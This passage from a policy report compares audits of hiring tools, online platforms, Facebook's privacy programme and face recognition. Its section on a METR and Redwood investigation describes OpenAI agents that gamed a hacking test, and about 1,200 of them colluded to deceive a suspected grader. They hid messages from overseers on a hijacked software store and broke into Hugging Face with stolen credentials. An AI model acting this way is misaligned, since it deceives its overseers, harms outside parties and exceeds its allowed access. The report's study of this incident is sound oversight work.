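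Brundage and colleagues warn that giving companies broad legal protection in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off. They think the case for protection is strongest when a user knowingly misuses a model in a way the developer could not plausibly have prevented even with best practices. A legislature that wanted to offer protection could start with those cases, require at least AAL-2, and withdraw the protection from a company that misled its auditor or ignored a serious finding.

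For other harms, a court can treat the audit as evidence, as it can under SB 813. That would help a company that had fixed the problems its auditor found, but not Calder if it had known for a year that 760 agents were using an unreviewed model and had done nothing.

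## When audits have found hidden problems and when they have not

Rewarding a company for having an audit makes sense only if audits find the problems they are meant to. Most of the evidence so far comes from audits of hiring software, social media and face recognition, because the first legally required audits of frontier developers have not yet begun. The cases differ widely, but the same questions apply to each: what the duty was, who chose and paid the auditor, what the auditor could see, what they found or missed, and what happened next.

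### New York City's hiring-tool audits

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since 5 July 2023, an employer may use an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer chooses and pays the auditor, and must post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

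Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the auditor mainly calculates and compares selection rates for each sex and racial group. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. To find a group's impact ratio, the auditor divides its selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If a tool scores applicants without selecting them, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

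Suppose a tool moves forward 120 of 400 white applicants and 54 of 200 Black applicants. The selection rates are 30% and 27%. If no other group does better than 30%, the impact ratio for Black applicants is:

0.27 / 0.30 = 0.9

American enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.4 has complied with it, although the employer may have broken other laws against discrimination.

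The ratio is also uncertain because many applicants don't state their race or sex, and the auditor leaves them out. Suppose another 100 applicants in the example did not state their race. If all of them were Black and the tool rejected every one, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 54 / 300, or 18%, and the ratio would fall to 0.6. If the tool moved all of them forward, the rate would be 154 / 300, or 51%, and the ratio would be 1.7. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) calculated this range for published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. They accept that the worst case is unlikely. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the share of ratios below 0.8 fell to 28%.

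### What the hiring audits showed

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) tested how easily a job seeker could find these audits. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13, and 11 employers had published both.

An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law or had no duty under it, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". The evidence therefore doesn't show that about 95% of the employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. If two employers buy the same software, only one of them might need an audit, depending on how each describes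 its own hiring process. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold for the four-fifths rule. But in a companion study, auditors told interviewers that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The law gives employers a reason to withhold poor results, because a low ratio on a public website could help someone sue for discrimination, whereas the researchers put the theoretical maximum fine for non-compliance at $547,500 a year. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the students began their search, though nobody outside the company knows why.

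Gerchick and colleagues later gathered every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 in all. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier result, because an audit can contain dozens of ratios and the 53% includes any audit with even one below 0.8. The audits revealed disparities that no applicant could have seen.

However, the quality of the evidence varied widely. In 83% of the audits, race or sex data was missing for some applicants. The rules let auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so readers often could not tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the audit. Auditors may also use test data when there is too little real data, and one audit relied on scores from a random-number generator, which cannot show how the tool treats real people. Many employers also seem to have missed the required yearly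 audit, since the researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

### A second look at the city's enforcement

The city agency that enforces the law was poorly prepared for the job. Its commissioner told the city council in June 2025 that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the work (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The agency relied mainly on complaints and received few of them.

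In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the agency's first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff called the city's information line with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the agency. The lack of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

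The agency had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether employers had posted the results properly. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, one of the firms that perform most of these audits.

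Nobody has established that all 17 were violations. But both reviewers had the same published material, so the difference between their counts of one and 17 must come mostly from how they read it. The agency did not use its workbook for such reviews or ask the city's technology office for help in this case, though it could have done both. An official who receives an Illinois audit report in 2028 could also miss a breach, even if the report contains everything needed to spot it.

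The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding unreported violations, or to fully investigate the violations the Comptroller had identified. An agency that waits for complaints is unlikely to find evidence of widespread non-compliance even if it exists. Enforcement may have become stricter since then. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has a new commissioner, more staff and a new data-analysis division. The article also advises employers to list their automated hiring tools.

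Connecticut's law on hiring tools, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on Local Law 144 but leaves out the audit requirement. Employers must notify applicants about a tool, and a court hearing a discrimination claim may consider whether the employer tested it for bias (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). This gives employers some reason to test honestly, but applicants will see the results only if a dispute arises.

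### Europe's platform audits

The EU's Digital Services Act sets a much wider audit requirement for online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37, each must pay an independent auditor to assess its compliance at least once a year. The company chooses the auditor and must give it access to relevant data and premises. For each duty under the Act, the auditor gives one of three opinions: positive, positive with comments, or negative (Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025)).

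Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) contain the duties most like those of a frontier developer. They require a platform to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as threats to elections, public health or fundamental rights. The first round of audits, published at the end of 2024, covered the services of 19 companies. EY, Deloitte and KPMG, all large accounting firms, carried out 17 of the 19 audits. Albert (2025) read all 19 reports for *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* Most opinions on Articles 34 and 35 were positive or positive with comments, and only X, formerly Twitter, received a negative one.

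Albert found that the auditors had mostly checked procedures, such as whether a platform had documented its risk assessment and linked each risk to a countermeasure. They rarely judged whether the assessment was any good. For example, a platform must assess the risks of a new feature before launch if the feature is likely to have a critical impact. Auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when to do this, but none identified a feature that should have been assessed and was not, because that would have required deciding what "critical" means.

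Four platforms (AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok) received no opinion on these duties because the European Commission was already investigating them. An industry group to which the large firms belong had advised auditors to withhold an opinion in such cases because the Commission might have evidence they had not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them. The first reason has some merit, but an auditor can limit an opinion to the evidence it has seen. Under the industry group's approach, the public gets no audit opinion on the platforms that worry the regulator most.

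X's auditor, FTI Consulting, gave opinions anyway. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendations, moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X said it had a separate assessment of risks from data but could not produce it. X also had a policy of leaving more borderline posts up while showing them to fewer people. FTI objected that X had counted this policy only as a protection and had not considered that it might also create risks.

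X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about what the law required. It then hired another auditor, BDO, which belongs to the industry group. In the second round, published in November 2025, BDO gave no opinion on the duties under investigation. The negative opinion therefore disappeared without X having fixed the problems. The two audits suggest that a company's choice of auditor can determine whether the public learns of problems.

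The second round of audits covered 23 services, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). Auditors gave the most negative opinions on content moderation duties, so KPMG and its competitors were willing to criticise clients on some subjects. These duties include concrete tasks, such as telling users why a platform removed their post, which an auditor can check in a sample of cases.

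Regulators have since found faults at some of the same platforms. In June 2025 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that AliExpress had not properly assessed and limited the spread of illegal products, duties on which its auditor had given no opinion. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules. The audits contributed little to that fine, because the Commission had published its preliminary findings against X in July 2024, before the first audit reports came out. When it announced the fine, the Commission had still not decided whether X had broken its risk-management duties, so nobody yet knows whether FTI was right.

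### Facebook's privacy assessments

In an older American case, an assessor with inside access missed a scandal that the company already knew about. In 2012 Facebook settled charges by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had deceived users about their privacy. The settlement required Facebook to run a privacy programme and have an independent professional assess it every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC, with the FTC's approval, and paid for its work. PwC's assessment for February 2015 to February 2017 found that Facebook's privacy controls were effective enough to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' information.

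Halfway through that period, in December 2015, a newspaper reported that an academic, Aleksandr Kogan, had passed Facebook users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. About 270,000 people had installed Kogan's personality quiz, which also collected data on their friends, up to 87 million people in all. Facebook told Kogan and the firm to delete the data and accepted their assurances that they had. It did not inform the affected users until 2018, after a former Cambridge Analytica employee spoke to journalists. A heavily redacted version of PwC's assessment became public that spring, and the readable text contained no warning of the misuse.

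PwC did roughly what the settlement required. It tested the controls that Facebook's management said it had, but those controls could work as described while outside developers misused the data. An assessor could confirm that every developer had agreed not to sell users' data without learning whether any of them had sold it. The FTC later alleged that Facebook had relied on developers' acceptance of its terms without first screening the developers, and had been more lenient with those who brought in more money. Asking Facebook for a list of every known misuse of data, and what it had done about each, would probably have exposed the problem.

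The FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 and changed the assessor's role in a new order. The assessor must now gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, and may not rely primarily on what management says. The assessor reports every quarter to an independent committee of the board, and the FTC can remove an assessor. Facebook may not mislead the assessor and must report any incident in which outsiders misuse the data of 500 or more users.

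There is some evidence that these changes worked. In May 2023 the FTC announced that the assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme of the company, by then called Meta, and the FTC proposed further restrictions. Meta disputed the FTC's case. The new rules may not fully explain these findings, because any assessor would have looked harder at Facebook after Cambridge Analytica. But the first assessor had no duty to test independently, and an auditor of a frontier AI company who accepts the company's own description of its controls could miss serious problems in the same way.

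### METR and the attack on Hugging Face

METR investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, although no law required OpenAI to let outsiders do so. This was an investigation rather than an audit, because METR answered agreed questions about what had happened and did not test OpenAI against any criteria. It is still the best example of outsiders examining confidential evidence of dangerous behaviour at a frontier developer.

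The investigators did not discover the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), an OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July, and on 20 July the company found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

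OpenAI then invited two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, who spent six days at its offices over three visits. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes how they read messages that agents had left on an unauthorised message board, examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could not query the internal model behind most of the attack or search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but the investigators stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted in the text.

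They reconstructed the agents' motive. OpenAI had given the agents a hacking test in which many tasks were impossible to solve as intended. The agents soon worked out how to calculate the secret codes that served as proof of success. But they believed a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had obtained a code improperly, so about 1,200 of them worked together on ways to deceive it. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the grader worked. In fact, OpenAI was not using such a check, and the agents could have earned a perfect score by submitting the codes.

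The timeline also shows that OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. On 26 June, agents had gained administrator access to the company's software store and were already using the store to leave each other messages. Their activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI investigated, switched to a fresh copy of the store and approved new experiments on 7 July. Within about a day, agents were using the new copy to communicate. An auditor who examined the repair before the restart could have asked whether agents could still message each other.

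The investigators revised and expanded their account significantly after OpenAI gave them a fuller set of transcripts. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen because they contained signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out the gaps, and for the third visit OpenAI supplied almost 1,200, picked by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To check how complete the new set was, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had sent each one. They estimated that the set included the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

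However, the agreed scope left out whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how well it had investigated the incident, and whether its planned repairs would work. These are the questions a regulator would most want answered. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers why the safeguards failed, and the company hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

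The investigators also depended on OpenAI for their tools. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis, using roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues expect an entire AAL-1 audit to cost about that much. METR takes no payment for such assessments, but without the credits the investigators could not have covered nearly as much in the time they had.

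GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. The investigators caught it making errors and adopting the attackers' point of view. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, under a harmless-looking description. The model's analysis did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues found no proof that the model had lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

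*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* is also unusually frank about the investigators' own incentives. They knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and wrote that this had affected their judgment calls while drafting the report and negotiating redactions, though they stood by their conclusions. An auditor with a legal right of entry would not have to worry about being invited back. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post of the report called for the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American air accidents, required by law if companies won't agree to it.

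### Reviews that changed a developer's risk assessment

Outsiders can have more influence if a company consults them before it settles its conclusions. In 2025 OpenAI planned to release the weights of its gpt-oss models, which would let anyone retrain them for harmful purposes. To estimate how dangerous a retrained copy could be, OpenAI trained its own versions to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It then asked METR, SecureBio and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo to criticise the method.

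OpenAI gave the reviewers a draft paper, unpublished details of its training data and methods, and a one-hour session with the researchers. The reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as most urgent, and was free to ignore the rest. The review led to new analyses that improved the evidence, but OpenAI still released the models.

In its review of Anthropic's report on automated research, METR judged separately that the models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold and that the catastrophic risk was low. A compliance auditor would also want to separate these judgments, because a company that crosses its own threshold may have to add safeguards under its framework even if everyone agrees that the models are not yet dangerous.

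### Gender Shades and audits without permission

Some of the most influential AI auditors worked without asking the companies for help. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. Existing test sets contained mostly lighter-skinned faces, so the researchers assembled 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They sent these to the companies' public services and compared the error rates for darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. Error rates were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men but ranged from 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

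The companies responded within months. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on updated versions of the three products and added one product each from Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
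| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The two companies not covered by the first audit did about as badly as the first three had before that audit. This suggests that public criticism, rather than general progress in the technology, caused much of the first three companies' improvement. The researchers did not pick those three at random, so the comparison is not an experiment, and some of the improvement may be specific to this set of photographs. Amazon disputed the method.

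Buolamwini and Gebru succeeded with black-box access because the failure was visible in the products' answers, they knew the right answer for each photograph, and collecting wrong answers did no harm. Similar tests of a frontier model can show that it gives medical advice of different quality to different groups. Such tests would not have shown that agents were passing messages inside OpenAI, because in that case there was no public product to test.

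### Are audits a ritual?

Michael Power, an accounting professor, made the best-known case against auditing in *The Audit Society* (1997). He argued that auditors often find the work that matters too hard or expensive to examine, so they examine the organisation's system for controlling that work instead. Organisations respond by producing the records that auditors look for. The audit becomes a ritual that reassures people without checking very much, and when it fails, people usually call for more auditing. Critics of AI audits describe a related problem called "audit washing". Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu use the term in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022) to mean that a company presents a weak audit as proof of good conduct and so avoids real scrutiny. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warns that organisations have long used audits for regulatory arbitrage,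 which means getting around the purpose of a rule.

Much of the evidence above fits this description. PwC examined Facebook's system of controls while Facebook kept quiet about a misuse of data that it knew about. The first European audits mostly checked whether platforms had documented their risk assessments. In New York, one vendor announced that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but Gerchick and colleagues could not find the number of applicants in each group in the published version. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data was missing for most applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that firm had failed anyone.

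But Power's argument is hard to test, because a critic can dismiss an audit as superficial whether or not it finds problems. A more useful question is whether a company that broke the rules would get a different report from one that followed them. PwC's work for Facebook does badly by this standard, because Facebook had a serious problem and passed anyway. FTI's audit of X does better. Although FTI also looked mainly at procedures, it gave X negative opinions where X could not show that it had done the required analysis. Albert worries that even an audit like this encourages platforms to perfect their paperwork. That is a real danger, but a platform that has never analysed how its recommendations might cause harm is unlikely to be managing those risks well.

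Audits can also be more than a ritual. In Gujarat, audit firms that had been reporting false pollution readings became much more accurate once the companies they audited no longer chose them and someone rechecked their work. Even poor audits can help outsiders if companies have to publish them. The Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations in documents that existed only because Local Law 144 required them. PwC's assessment was worse for the public, because it was on file with the FTC for about a year as evidence that Facebook's controls worked.

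### Comparing the conditions

| Case | Who chose the auditor | Non-public evidence | What the auditor tested | What came to light | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring-tool audits, New York | Employer | Applicant data, sometimes from other employers or invented | Selection or scoring rates | A ratio below 0.8 in 53% of published audits | Little enforcement |
| Comptroller's review of the city | Comptroller's own office | The city agency's records | The agency's reviews and complaint system | 17 potential violations where the agency saw one | Agency accepted most recommendations |
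| First EU round, most platforms | Platform | Internal documents and data | Mainly procedures | Few serious faults in risk management; four platforms without an opinion | Requests for clearer policies |
| FTI's audit of X | Platform | Internal documents, some missing | Whether X had done the required analysis | Failures to assess several risks | X refused the recommendations and changed auditors |
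| PwC's assessment of Facebook, 2015–17 | Facebook, with FTC approval | Internal controls | Management's account of its controls | Nothing about Cambridge Analytica | No public action until the press exposed the misuse |
| Assessment of Facebook under the 2019 order | Facebook; FTC can remove the assessor | Evidence the assessor gathers independently | Whether the privacy programme works | Several gaps and weaknesses | FTC proposed further restrictions |
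| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI | Transcripts, messages and staff | What the agents did and why | Motive, methods and extent of the attack | OpenAI used the findings in its own report |
| Review of gpt-oss | OpenAI | Draft paper and unpublished methods | The method for estimating risk | 22 recommended changes | OpenAI adopted 11 |
| *Gender Shades* | The researchers themselves | None | The products' answers | Error rates of up to 34.7% for one group | All three companies improved their products |

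Access to confidential evidence helped, but it was neither sufficient nor always necessary. PwC had access and missed the main problem, while Buolamwini and Gebru found problems without it. A more consistent difference was that the auditors who found the most checked something they could observe, such as transcripts, error rates or a missing analysis, against an independent idea of what it should look like. Those who found the least started from the company's description of its controls. Anthropic's experiment with a planted objective also fits this pattern, because the successful teams searched the model and its training data instead of relying on the model's descriptions of itself.

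Letting companies choose their auditors had a less predictable effect. X chose FTI and OpenAI chose METR, and both auditors reported embarrassing facts. But X could replace FTI the next year, and METR's investigators admitted that they had future invitations in mind. A company's power over its auditor may therefore do more damage over several audits than in the first. If so, the first Illinois reports in 2028 could be more candid than later ones.

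How companies responded to audit findings depended largely on whether anyone could put pressure on them. Three face-recognition companies improved their systems under public criticism, without any legal requirement. X ignored a legally required audit, and New York employers could publish low ratios without having to change anything.

A single failure like PwC's is enough to show that a qualified outsider with inside access can miss a serious breach. But nine cases are too few to measure how much access, independence and the choice of test each matter, because even if each condition were simply present or absent, the three could combine in eight ways. The conditions also tend to occur together, since a company that picks its auditor often decides what the auditor sees.

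A bigger problem is that the well-known cases are unlikely to be typical, so counting them would give a poor estimate of how often audits succeed. The public learned that PwC had missed Cambridge Analytica's misuse of data because a former Cambridge Analytica employee talked. If an auditor misses a breach and nobody talks, the case looks the same as one where a competent auditor checked a compliant company. Successful audits can also go unnoticed when a company quietly fixes a fault before anyone writes about it.

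Comparisons within a single case are more reliable than comparisons between cases. X had two auditors in successive years under the same law, and METR revised its account when OpenAI supplied better data. The company stayed the same in each comparison, although other things changed. Researchers ran a randomised experiment only in Gujarat, and even there they could not separate the effects of their four reforms.
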